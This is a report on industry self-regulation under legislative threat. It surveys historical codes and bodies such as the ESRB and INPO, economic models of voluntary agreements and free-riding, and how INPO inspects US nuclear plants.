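# Industry self-regulation under threat of legislation: the historical cases and what they imply for AI labs

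## What is self-regulation under threat of legislation?

Industry self-regulation is an arrangement in which the firms in an industry write rules for themselves and pay for a body to enforce them. Firms have often set up such bodies when they faced the prospect of a law, a prosecution or a shutdown. The American video game industry is one example. On 9 December 1993, the US Senate held a hearing on violence in video games. *Coalition To Develop Rating System for Video Games* (Walsh, 1993) reports that a coalition of game producers and retailers announced plans for a rating system the same day. Twelve manufacturers, including Sega and Nintendo, then formed a trade association, according to Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators Votes*. In September 1994, that association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which still rates games by age and content.

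### From private rules to public rules

Some writers use "self-regulation" more broadly. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation*, a chapter about multinational companies, defines it as any rules that the regulated firms design and enforce themselves, which includes a single company's code of conduct. Such codes are common, and the chapter reports a KPMG survey in which 86.4 per cent of 1,000 large Canadian companies had one stating their values and principles. But a company can rewrite or drop its own code at any time, so single-firm codes matter here mainly as forerunners, like the age labels that Sega introduced in August 1993, four months before the Senate hearing.

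In co-regulation an industry body does part of the rule-making or inspection, and a public authority approves, checks or enforces it. In Australian telecoms, for example, the main industry association drafts the codes, but a 1997 statute requires consultation with the public, consumer groups and the competition authority before the communications regulator can register one. A statutory self-regulatory organisation is closer to a state regulator. The industry funds it, the law gives it powers over its members, and a government agency supervises it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, is the usual example.

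These arrangements range from private to public. At the private end, a trade association writes a code and no official takes an interest. At the public end, an agency writes the rules, inspects firms and punishes violations. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 consumer schemes, borrows five terms for the schemes in between. A scheme is "tacit" if the state gives it little open support but still influences firms by its presence, and "facilitated" if officials openly back it but no statute does. "Devolved" schemes, which include the statutory self-regulatory organisation, have powers in law. In "delegated" schemes, a public authority assigns its own statutory duties to the industry body. In "co-operative" schemes, the regulator and the firms run statutory regulation together.

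Voluntary schemes can become mandatory. The US toy industry's association wrote a safety standard in 1976, and by 2012 it had become a mandatory federal rule. Terms for these schemes also vary. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl reserve "co-regulation" for rules that public and private actors make jointly, and call private rule-making inside a statutory framework "regulated self-regulation". Both count as co-regulation in this report.

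A code without legal force can still tightly constrain firms if a gatekeeper enforces it. A gatekeeper is a business, such as a cinema chain, wholesaler, retailer or insurer, that firms need in order to operate or reach customers, and that can refuse to deal with those that break the code. For example, a publisher that cares little about a trade association's disapproval may still follow the code if wholesalers would otherwise refuse to carry its magazines.

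### What counts as a threat

A legislative threat is the prospect of binding public rules that firms consider likely enough to act on. Héritier and Lehmkuhl stress that such threats are probabilistic, so a firm's response depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to carry the threat out, and in what form. Each threat also contains a promise, usually unspoken, that the law will not come if the firms change their ways. Senator Joseph Lieberman made this bargain fairly plain in 1993. According to Mental Floss' *'Finish Him!'*, he would have preferred a ban on the most violent games but saw the constitutional difficulty, so he asked for ratings and threatened government oversight if none appeared.

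In *Legislative Threats*, the legal scholar Halfteck (2006) describes this as a second-order system of social control, in which legislators set incentives and the threatened groups write the rules of conduct. These groups become, in practice, "islands of self-regulation". In his account, the state's traditional role shrinks and the groups gain power.

Officials sometimes threaten less openly, so Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, defines a "regulatory threat" broadly, as any public or private statement or act by which officials with regulatory power convey, even by implication, that they want firms to behave differently. He classifies threats by how public and how formal they are. He expects hearings, policy papers and formal requests for information to influence firms more, because they suggest that officials are more committed to regulating. But informal pressure can also be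 enough. When Richard Wiley, chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, pressed broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" policy to protect minors, he maintained that he was only offering some thoughts, and the broadcasters swiftly complied.

A definition this broad is useful for describing how officials behave but less useful for testing whether threats matter, because officials comment on nearly every industry and one could credit almost any code to some remark. If we instead ask whether firms believed a rule was likely enough to act on, we at least allow for cases in which no threat existed.

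Álvarez Ugarte also separates threats of new rules from threats to enforce old ones. British internet providers faced the second kind in 1996, when they risked prosecution under existing law. Their case still belongs in the comparison because they too had to choose between policing themselves and waiting for the state to do it.

### Forestalling, lasting and restraining

People who say that a code "worked" may mean any of three things. The code may have forestalled a law because the industry adopted voluntary rules first. (The OECD calls this "pre-empting" regulation, but in American law "preemption" means federal law overriding state law.) The self-regulatory body may have lasted. Or it may have restrained its members, so that they acted differently than they otherwise would have. Any of these can happen without the others.

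The European plastics industry's environmental agreement is close to a pure case of forestalling. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental agreements in the PVC and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation had prompted firms to regulate themselves. No public authority strictly monitored the plastics agreement or punished breaches, and Héritier and Lehmkuhl, drawing on the study, judge that it lacked efficacy. The paper agreement had just as little government control but performed better, probably because strong market incentives pushed firms in the same direction. Two industries are too few to be sure of the cause, especially as campaign groups put pressure on PVC and not on paper. Still, the plastics case shows that an industry can satisfy legislators without solving the problem.

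A scheme's survival is even weaker evidence that it works. From 1985 the Direct Marketing Association, an American trade body, ran a free list for people who did not want telephone sales calls. Participation was voluntary, and the association could punish only its own members. The list ran for years before the government found it ineffective and turned to a binding rule with civil penalties.

Other schemes fail quickly. In the early 1990s American companies sold entertainment and information by telephone at premium rates, and tens of thousands of customers found charges on their bills for services they had thought were free. The industry's two associations opposed government regulation and drew up their own plan, which required firms to disclose all charges and prohibited false advertising and obscene programming. Some local telephone companies blocked the numbers for customers who asked.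 Deception remained widespread, and in 1992 Congress passed a law requiring the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to write rules.

Self-regulation can also forestall a rule without ending the threat of one. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the unexpectedly large mobile-phone bill. The wireless industry's association revised its code in 2011 to promise customers free usage alerts, and the commission put its rule on hold. It kept the right to act if companies did not comply, and it published their progress on a website. In the European plastics case, by contrast, the threat did not outlast the adoption of the code.

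Treating the three outcomes as one tends to make self-regulation look better than it is, because survival and the absence of a law are easier to observe than restraint. The literature is also skewed, since the OECD's 23 case studies leave out areas where self-regulation failed, and most had no independent evaluation. They can be used to describe established schemes but not to estimate a success rate. Bowen (2019) is more pessimistic, citing mounting evidence that industry-led schemes too often bring no social benefit and leave the original problem unsolved.

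### Six features for comparing the bodies

Self-regulatory bodies as different as a film censor and a reactor inspectorate can be compared on six features: the threat that produced the body, the share of the industry it covers, how specific its rules are, who inspects, what a violator loses, and the body's link to the state.

The useful details about the threat are who made it, how close the law or prosecution was, and whether the threat persisted after the industry acted. It also matters how much of the industry a code covers, because free-riders benefit from the code without taking on its burdens. If a code forestalls a law, firms that never signed the code escape the law too. The OECD finds that broad coverage is easier to achieve in an industry with few firms, where members can agree on rules and spot cheating. Having few firms also makes it easier for them to collude against competitors.

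An inspector can check compliance with a code that bans a named practice, but has almost nothing to check if the code tells members to advertise "responsibly". Industries have a reason to prefer the vague version, since members with different interests must all consent. Their compromise is often weaker than what some of them would have accepted alone.

Inspections may be done by the firm itself, the industry body's staff or outsiders, and whoever pays for them need not have full control. The Cosmetic Ingredient Review, which has assessed the safety of ingredients in American cosmetics since 1976, is funded by the industry's trade association. The association's president chairs the review's seven-member steering committee, which also includes a dermatologist, a toxicologist and a consumer representative. Without inspection, the adoption of standards does not reliably show that firms follow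 them. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, but a government survey of borrowers the following year found that the lenders did not fully comply.

A company that violates the code may face no penalty, or it may lose a seal of approval, its membership, or, if a gatekeeper enforces the code, its access to the market. The state can increase the penalty. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, refers companies that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. Some governments make membership of a financial-services scheme a condition of a licence, so expulsion could put a company out of business.

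The link to the state is where the body sits between private and public rules, and formal powers only partly show this. Governments had a formal role in developing fewer than half of the schemes the OECD studied, but in a number of the others officials gave informal advice and watched from behind the scenes, which a count of statutes and signed agreements would miss.

### The cases

The dates below are when each industry adopted its code or set up its body. The middle column lists the threat the industry faced at the time, but this does not prove that the threat led to the code or body.

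| Date | Threat | Body or code |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Federal censorship bills and a Catholic boycott of cinemas | Production Code Administration (US film studios) |
| 1934 | Strict new controls on alcohol after the end of Prohibition | US distillers' advertising code |
| 1953, 1991, 2014 | Statutory press regulation, raised by successive public inquiries | Press Council, Press Complaints Commission and Independent Press Standards Organisation (UK) |
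| 1954 | Senate hearings on comics and delinquency; state and local bans | Comics Code Authority (US) |
| 1964 | Federal rules on cigarette advertising and health warnings | Cigarette Advertising Code (US) |
| 1968 | State and local laws classifying films for children | Film industry's Code and Rating Administration (US) |
| 1979 | Tighter federal control or closure of reactors after the Three Mile Island accident | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) |
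| 1985, 1988 | Chemical-safety laws after the Bhopal disaster | Responsible Care (Canada, then US) |
| 1994 | Senate hearings and a bill on video-game ratings | Entertainment Software Rating Board (US) |
| 1996 | Prosecution of internet providers over child sexual abuse images | Internet Watch Foundation (UK) |
| 1999–2000 | Federal privacy rules for online advertising | Network Advertising Initiative (US) |
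| 2023 | Proposed AI laws in the US and Europe | Frontier Model Forum (developers of the most capable AI models) |

Every industry in the table created a self-regulatory body or a code. Industries that ignored a threat of legislation, or whose firms could not agree on a code, left fewer records, so the table makes threats seem to lead to self-regulation more often than they do.

### The claim and its rivals

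The cases will test the claim that an industry restrains itself mainly where government could step in. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", where "hierarchy" means decisions that legislatures and executives can impose. The claim combines two propositions, that firms need a threat before they will write a code and that they need continuing public pressure before they will obey it. The paper case supports only the first, while the PVC case supports both, since the threat produced an agreement and the lack of later control left it weak.

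Héritier and Lehmkuhl's wider collection of European studies also has mixed findings. Negotiations between employers and trade unions over labour rules depended heavily on the threat of legislation. In competition policy, the European Commission became more effective because it manoeuvred against governments that wanted to trim its powers, not because of such a threat. In at least one case, a threat did harm. The Commission credibly threatened to tighten the rules on intermodal transport in Europe, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and water, and the industry's attempt to regulate itself then collapsed.

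In rival explanations, the pressure to self-regulate comes from outside the legislature. Consumers can boycott, and investors can press for change at annual meetings. *Public and Private Interests in Global Regulation* describes activists who target companies directly after failing to persuade governments. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have their own reason to inspect. Firms may also share a reputation, so that one firm's failure damages every firm in the industry and competitors have an interest in each other's conduct. The drug industry, for example, has strict marketing standards partly because bad practice by some companies would undermine trust in all of them. Engineers or editors may keep to a standard out of professional pride, because they care what their colleagues think. In *Self-Governance in Science*, Maurer uses economics to look for the market factors that make private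 standards stable and enforceable.

Rival explanations for self-regulation are strongest where no government can act. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* argues that companies step in because some problems, such as depleted ocean fisheries, cross borders and have no public institution to govern them. European merchants did something similar in the sixteenth century, settling disputes over long-distance trade under their own rules, independent of any political jurisdiction. States later adopted and codified much of that merchant law.

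In most of the cases these forces arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. A scandal damages an industry's reputation, angers its customers and prompts legislators to respond within the same few months. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led environmentalists and sympathetic executives to draft a set of principles for corporate conduct, and it also led Congress to pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Better evidence comes from periods when one force was present without another, such as when the threat of legislation faded while the industry's reputation stayed at risk, or when a boycott began and no bill was expected.

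## Why would an industry restrain itself before a law is passed?

Economists who study voluntary environmental agreements explain an industry's early restraint as a response to the expected cost of a law, which is the cost of complying with it multiplied by the probability that it passes. Firms do better to accept a code if it costs them less than that.

Suppose a law would cost an industry 100 and protect the public fully against some harm, while a voluntary code would cost 30 and give 60 per cent of that protection. If the law has a 20 per cent chance of passing, waiting costs the firms 20 on average, so they refuse the code. If the chance is 50 per cent, waiting costs them 50 on average, so they adopt it. They switch at 30 per cent, where waiting and the code both cost 30.

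Without a code, the public's expected protection equals the law's probability, so even odds give it an expected 50 per cent. A code that forestalls the law gives it 60 per cent for certain, which is an improvement only when the law's probability is below 0.6. Between 0.3 and 0.6, firms and the public both gain. At 0.8, firms gain even more because the code costs them 30 instead of an expected 80, but the public's expected protection falls from 80 per cent to 60. Since firms gain most from a code when the law is likely, and the public then loses, an industry's enthusiasm for a code is, if anything, a reason for legislators to keep pursuing the bill.

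This calculation counts protection but not what firms save. If full protection is worth 200 to the public and the law's probability is 0.7, the public loses 20 in expected protection under the code and the firms save 40. Society gains 20 overall, though nobody compensates the public. The example also assumes that firms follow the code, that the code stops the bill, and that everyone agrees on the law's probability. Firms that put it at 0.2 will refuse the code even if the bill's sponsors are sure it will pass.

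### How strict a code can officials get?

The example fixes the code's terms in advance, but officials can usually negotiate them. If the law has even odds of passing, the firms would pay up to 50 to avoid it. The code costs them only 30, so officials could get them to spend up to 20 more on protection by bargaining harder.

Segerson and Miceli modelled this kind of bargain between a regulator and a polluter in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), published in a journal in 1998 as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. An agreement can be cheaper than a law because it lets the firm choose how to cut pollution and reduces administrative costs. They found that when only one firm is involved, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. The more likely legislation is, the more pollution the firm generally agrees to cut. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement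 can achieve the level of abatement that is best for society, but it does not always do so.

Their result qualifies the warning about likely laws. The public loses when officials accept the industry's opening offer, but at a probability of 0.8, officials could hold out for a code that costs the industry nearly 80. A code that strict might protect the public better than the chance of a law.

Officials may also bargain badly or have different goals from the legislature. Hansen (1997) modelled several ways of making and carrying out policy and could not rule out agreements that raise firms' costs and lower social welfare, even when the legislature could veto them. By contrast, Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, found that an agreement that improves welfare always emerges in a model where a green lobby and a polluters' lobby compete to influence the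 legislature and their spending determines the law's probability. Neither result is general, because each depends on who can bargain in the model and what the legislature would otherwise have done.

Many of these models also leave out the trouble firms have in agreeing among themselves. Brau and Carraro (2011) point out in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that in much of the literature, a single representative or a monopolist negotiates for the whole industry.

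### Codes that keep citizens from campaigning

Legislators often act only under pressure, and applying that pressure is expensive. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) presents a model in which firms use a code to persuade citizens that campaigning for a law is not worth the trouble.

The model has three stages. First, firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise, which means paying to inform themselves, agree on a strategy and lobby. If they organise, the firms lobby against them, and the contest determines how much more pollution the law requires firms to cut. Finally, the firms compete in the market under whatever rules result.

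Firms could choose a code strong enough to make campaigning for a law not worthwhile. Suppose full protection is worth 100 to citizens, and a campaign has a 0.4 chance of winning a law that provides it. Without a code, campaigning is worth 40 to them. If a code already gives 60 per cent of the protection, a law would add only 40, so campaigning is worth 16. A group whose campaign would cost 25 would therefore campaign if there were no code, but not if the code existed.

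But the firms can offer that group less than 60 per cent. A code giving 37.5 per cent leaves 62.5 for the law to add, and a 0.4 chance of 62.5 is worth 25, the same as the campaign would cost. An industry that cares only about profit will offer 37.5 per cent and no more. A group whose campaign costs 50 would never have fought, so firms can ignore it. A group that can campaign for 10 would fight unless the code gave at least 75 per cent, and the industry may find that too expensive and take its chances with the legislature. Maxwell and colleagues therefore expect firms to forestall laws when the cost of campaigning is neither very high nor very low for citizens.

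They also judge codes more favourably than the opening example suggested. Under their conditions, any code that stops citizens from campaigning leaves them better off than a campaign would have. The group with campaign costs of 25 gets 37.5 per cent protection instead of an expected 40, but it saves the 25. If the code had left the group worse off, it would have campaigned. The argument fails if citizens have already paid for their campaign when the industry announces its code, and legislators then drop the bill without the citizens' agreement. Those citizens lose the protection and save nothing. A code announced in the week of a Senate hearing is therefore harder to defend on these grounds than one announced before anyone has organised.

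Maxwell and colleagues draw two lessons for policy from the model. Competition authorities should let firms coordinate their voluntary restraint, because firms acting together can forestall a law in more circumstances than firms acting separately. Governments should also be cautious about subsidizing citizens' lobbying, because if campaigns become too cheap, firms may give up on voluntary measures, leaving both firms and citizens worse off. Both lessons depend on the strong assumptions that firms are identical, that voluntary and compulsory abatement cost the same, and that lobbying by one side barely changes the effectiveness of the other side's next dollar. The most important assumption is that firms cannot go back on the restraint they have chosen. Even if all of this holds, voluntary restraint may fall short of what would be best for society, because lobbying already makes laws too weak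 and voluntary restraint can be even further from the ideal.

### Uncertain threats

Segerson (2018) reports in her review of the field, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, that some scholars think voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat. The opening example fits this view, because the code always becomes more attractive as the law becomes more likely. But Lyon and Maxwell (2004) showed in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that this isn't always true when firms also have to satisfy a campaign group.

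In the model, an environmental group decides whether to pay for a campaign. If it does, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with a fixed probability. A higher probability raises the law's expected cost to the industry, but it also makes the campaign more attractive to the group, so the industry must offer a stricter code to prevent the campaign. The cost of the code rises with the square of the protection it gives. With the formulas rescaled so that the law costs the industry 100, a code giving 60 per cent of the law's protection costs 36, a little more than in the worked example. The table applies the rescaled formulas to a group whose campaign costs a tenth of what the law would be worth to it.

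| Probability that the law passes after a campaign | Weakest code that prevents the campaign (share of the law's protection) | Cost of that code | Expected cost if the industry waits | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None needed | 0 | 0 | Nothing, because the group never campaigns |
| 0.15 | 33% | 11 | 15 | Adopts the code |
| 0.50 | 80% | 64 | 50 | Waits |
| 0.80 | 87.5% | 77 | 80 | Adopts the code |

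An industry will restrain itself when the threat of a law is weak, because preventing the law then costs little, and when the law is nearly certain, because preventing it is then worth almost any cost. At probabilities from about 0.17 to 0.75 with these numbers, the industry prefers to risk the law. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an issue that gains political support over the years may therefore see some early voluntary action, then a quiet period, then a second burst of voluntary action as the law comes close. The range in which firms take the risk shrinks as campaigns become more expensive, and it can vanish.

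Firms may also be unsure how much a campaign would cost the group. Lyon and Maxwell simulated this by widening the range of possible costs while keeping the average the same. When campaigns were expensive on average, the extra uncertainty raised the industry's best level of self-regulation from 64 to 74 per cent of what the law would require, because firms did more to guard against a group that might be cheap to mobilise. When campaigns were cheap on average, the best level fell from 90 to 78 per cent, because nothing less than the full law would have deterred a group with the lowest costs, so firms aimed to deter only a group with the highest costs.

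These results come from a deliberately simple model with one industry, one group and perfect enforcement of any law that passes. Threats still matter in the model, since every voluntary measure is a response to one. But the results undermine the inference that if an industry adopts a code when legislation is only a distant threat, something other than the threat must have played a part.

### Free-riders and the smallest workable coalition

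The example so far has treated the industry as a single actor. Now assume it consists of five equal firms and the law has a 0.4 probability of passing. The law would cost each firm 20, so each firm's expected loss is 8. The code still costs 30 in total, whoever pays, and it prevents the law for all five.

| Firms that carry the code | Cost to each | Expected loss to each without the code | Result |
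|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8 | Worth paying, but any one firm gains by leaving |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8 | Worth paying, and nobody gains by leaving |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | Not worth paying, so the code collapses |

When all five firms take part in the code, any one of them can leave, pay nothing and still escape the law, because the other four will carry on at 7.5 each, less than the 8 each would expect to lose from the law. A second departure would end the code, because the remaining three would give up rather than pay 10 each to avoid an expected loss of 8. Each of the four therefore stays, since leaving would replace a payment of 7.5 with an expected loss of 8.

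Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, proved that the threat of a tax can lead some firms to cut emissions even when others do nothing. In their model, a regulator limits an industry's total emissions and promises to tax every firm if the industry exceeds the limit. Their simplest case has two identical firms, each earning 100 with no restrictions. If both cut emissions equally to meet the target, each earns 96. If only one takes part, it has to make the whole cut and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with 64. Each firm earns most when the other makes the whole cut, but if the other does nothing, it still earns more by making the cut itself than by paying the tax. One firm therefore makes the whole cut, and the industry meets the target.

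Dawson and Segerson found that with more firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members do at least as well as they would under the tax. In any larger group, a member can leave without ending the agreement, and one does. Free-riding doesn't prevent an agreement in their model, but it makes it wasteful, because a few firms make deep and expensive cuts while others make none. In the two-firm case, the firms' combined earnings before tax are 184 under the agreement and 192 under the tax, but they prefer the agreement because they don't have to pay the tax.

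A second stable outcome is possible, in which no firm takes part. In the five-firm example, no firm will pay 30 alone to avoid an expected loss of 8, so each does nothing if it expects the others to do nothing. A trade association can help by getting four firms to commit at the same time. Dawson and Segerson think firms might settle on the better outcome because none of them is worse off there. Segerson and Miceli were less confident, and concluded that the potential for free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

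The more likely legislation is, the more free-riders a code can survive. At a probability of 0.8, each firm expects to lose 16, so two firms could cover the code's full cost at 15 each while the other three paid nothing. A stronger threat can thus produce a code with fewer members. If the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.35, each firm's expected loss falls to 7, and the four firms that were paying 7.5 each are better off stopping. The code could then survive only if the free-rider rejoined and all five paid 6 each.

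This result depends heavily on the assumption that firms are equal. Suppose one company is half the industry and four small ones share the rest. At a probability of 0.4, the large company expects to lose 20 and each small one 5. If they split the code's cost by size, two small firms can leave and the remaining companies will just break even. If the large company leaves, the small ones must pay 7.5 each, more than the 5 they expect to lose, and the code collapses. The large company therefore cannot free-ride, but it can block any code. This pattern fits a European Environment Agency survey quoted by Dawson and Segerson. The agency found a high degree of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements run through trade associations, and worried that it could bring down whole agreements.

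Firms also differ in how much they would lose under a code. If the code bans a firm's best-selling product, that firm might lose 12 from the code but expect to lose only 8 from the law, and appeals to the common interest will not make it join. Another firm may already meet the bill's standard, so it loses nothing if the bill passes and may even welcome a law that burdens its competitors.

Dawson and Segerson also assume that the tax is certain to follow if the industry misses its target. The fourth firm in the example stays because its departure would visibly bring back the threat. If it can stay on the membership list and quietly stop complying, it saves 7.5 and the threat may never return. A code therefore needs inspection even when every member wants it to survive.

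### After legislators shelve the bill

A code that forestalls a law also removes the reason for obeying the code. Suppose legislators turn to other matters once the industry has adopted its code, and the probability of a law falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The industry's expected cost from the law then falls from 40 to 10. If the code costs 30 every year, firms would rather abandon it, or weaken it until it costs them no more than 10. They may still have signed in good faith, because the code cost less than the expected cost of the law at the time.

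Models in which firms restrain themselves to forestall a law largely assume that the firms cannot abandon that restraint later. Maxwell and colleagues treat it as binding, and give examples in which it might be: a factory with cleaner technology built into it, a logging company that has sold an environmental group the right to dictate its methods, or a brand that has tied its image to clean production. Lyon and Maxwell likewise treat it as an irreversible investment. A company that has already paid for a filter saves little by removing it. But a firm has to keep obeying a code that limits what it publishes, advertises or sells, and doing so costs it something every day. Compliance with such codes would probably decline faster.

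Legislators who foresee the decay have a reason not to shelve the bill, and firms that expect the bill to stay active have less reason to offer a code. If the law still has a 0.2 chance of passing after the industry adopts its code, and complying with the code doesn't reduce the cost of complying with the law, firms in the worked example would adopt the code only if the law's probability without it were above 0.5, instead of 0.3. So each side needs some assurance that the other will keep its promise.

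Firms have a reason to keep complying if legislators can revive the threat and somebody notices when compliance stops. If abandoning the code would restore the law's probability to 0.4 only when the breach was discovered, and half of breaches were discovered, abandoning it would have an expected cost of 20, less than the 30 it saves. Compliance would pay only if the chance of discovery exceeded three in four. In the bill-shock case, the Federal Communications Commission addressed both conditions by keeping its proposed rule on hold and publishing the companies' progress. Reviving the threat is harder for a legislature than for a regulator with a rule already drafted, because the citizens who campaigned the first time may have disbanded and would have to pay to organise again.

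A gatekeeper can keep a code going even when no bill is in prospect. If retailers refuse to stock a violator's products and the refusal costs the violator 10, each of the five firms will pay 6 to stay in good standing. The refusal also removes the free-rider's advantage, since a firm outside the code now loses 10 instead of nothing. But turning away products costs retailers sales, so if they do it only because they fear the same law, they will become less willing as that fear fades. A gatekeeper with its own reasons to enforce the code, such as an insurer, is more dependable.

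An industry's shared reputation lasts longer than most bills, but it gives each firm limited reason to follow a voluntary code because the firm bears only part of the damage it causes. Suppose one of five firms saves 6 units by ignoring the code, and the added risk of scandal costs the industry 20, spread evenly. The cheat bears 4 of that and is still 2 better off. The other four firms together lose 16, so they have a strong interest in catching it. A shared reputation therefore supports a code best when the other firms can inspect the cheat and impose a penalty greater than the 2 it gains.

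## How does the nuclear operators' institute hold its members to account?

American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and put pressure on any company whose failings endanger the rest. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and enforces the law. INPO now has 22 members. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, it reports that every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, so no operator has so far benefited from the scheme while staying outside it.

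### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 one of the reactors at Three Mile Island partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Physics Today reported that it blamed "people-related problems" more than equipment. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training was deficient, their procedures were unclear, and the organisations involved had failed to learn from earlier incidents. According to Time's *Energy*, the training had met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, which Kemeny's commission found "shallow".

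A company could obey the safety rules and still run a dangerous plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended strict government standards, but it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". It wanted self-regulation in addition to the law, whereas most of the codes in this comparison were meant to forestall legislation.

After the Three Mile Island accident, operators could be sure of stricter regulation. The NRC also stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what changes the accident required, which delayed plants on which utilities had already spent heavily. Fines mattered much less, because the $155,000 that the NRC proposed for Three Mile Island's operator was the most the law allowed.

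The worst prospect was a second accident, after which the government might have closed even plants whose operators had done nothing wrong. According to *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, an NRC commissioner said in 1985 that the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50-50. Because another accident remained possible after INPO was created, operators still had reason to watch each other.

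*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's book and the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation, calls the result "communitarian regulation". The title fits the operators' position because each company's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country.

INPO's members fund and govern it. Its budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each company has. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board and elect its president. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, can comment but has no vote. The chief executives INPO is supposed to hold to account could therefore cut its funding or replace its president, but they have mostly wanted it to be strict with the other companies and accepted that it would be strict with them too.

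### One evaluation, step by step

INPO teams visit each station about every two years. Since 2021 they have alternated between a full peer review, run to the standards of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and a smaller visit whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. To prepare for both, INPO collects operating data from stations every month, and a monitoring leader, who typically follows about six stations, looks for signs of decline. Evaluators may also watch the plant during an outage, when the workload is high.

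A full review brings 18 to 25 experts to the site. INPO borrows many of its evaluators from other utilities, so a maintenance manager from one company may inspect maintenance at another. The evaluators watch people at work, examine equipment and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with INPO's written performance objectives, which cover 15 areas, including operations, engineering and radiological protection. The objectives often exceed federal requirements.

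The team then writes up each shortfall as an "area for improvement" and records its causes. INPO keeps these documents private, but some from the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania became public because the president of Philadelphia Electric sent them to the NRC (Austin, 1988). One 1985 finding was that managers and supervisors were not involved enough in the day-to-day monitoring and coaching of their staff. The evaluators recommended that managers observe work more often and check that staff had fixed known problems. They also noted a related finding from the year before.

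INPO gives the station an overall score from 1, the best, to 5. The evaluators present the results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting, where they also raise concerns they cannot yet prove. After the 1984 evaluation of Peach Bottom, for example, they told the company that plant managers believed head office might overturn any strong action to enforce high standards. INPO left that kind of judgement out of its formal report.

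The next, wider audience is chief executives from across the industry. They meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on INPO's plant evaluations, according to the August 2010 Claims Journal article *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. Those with poorly performing stations have to explain to the others what went wrong and what they will do about it.

INPO then checks whether the station has made the corrections. It places each station in one of several monitoring categories, and gives weak stations more visits, more help and, if necessary, a recovery plan. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, reports that just under 70 per cent of stations were in the lightest monitoring category. INPO wants 90 per cent there by 2030.

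Evaluators also check what a station has done about accidents and faults elsewhere, which addresses Kemeny's complaint that organisations had not learned from earlier incidents. Operators must report events to INPO, the most urgent within six working days. INPO analyses these events and sends warnings to all its members, who must act on the recommendations in the two most serious kinds of warning.

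### Peers, insurers and shared liability

INPO cannot fine a member or close a reactor. If a company ignores it, INPO's president takes the matter up with the company's chief executive, then with its board. The company may have to appear before INPO's board, and INPO can suspend its membership. Most of the pressure comes earlier, from other chief executives who know the business and have money at stake. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the press in 2010, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." He said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear station, and knew less about its coal plants.

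The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, adds a financial penalty, because the results of INPO's evaluations affect premiums. The utilities that own the insurer have told INPO to give it their evaluation reports, which it reads for anything that affects whether it should insure a plant. In November 1984, for instance, Philadelphia Electric authorised INPO to share its reports because the insurer had made this a condition of cover. NRC rules require operators to insure their plants against damage, which gives the insurer more power over them.

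Another kind of insurance gives companies a reason to care about reactors they do not own. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private liability cover for harm to the public, currently $500 million per site. If an accident's damages exceed that amount, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. A company with four reactors could owe about $640 million for an accident at a competitor's plant.

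But this shared liability probably had little to do with INPO's founding, because in 1979 the maximum charge was only $5 million per reactor. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988. Careful and careless operators also pay the same rate, so the charge gives careful operators a reason to support strict inspections but leaves INPO and the insurer to put pressure on careless ones. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so operators do not face the full cost of a catastrophe.

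### Training and confidentiality

Federal regulation makes direct use of INPO's work on training. The NRC's 1993 training rule requires plants to train their staff systematically, and the agency accepts accreditation by the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which INPO supports, as evidence that they do. The board draws on 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and other industries, some of whom the NRC nominates. Five of them decide each case, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board reviews each training programme every six years and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

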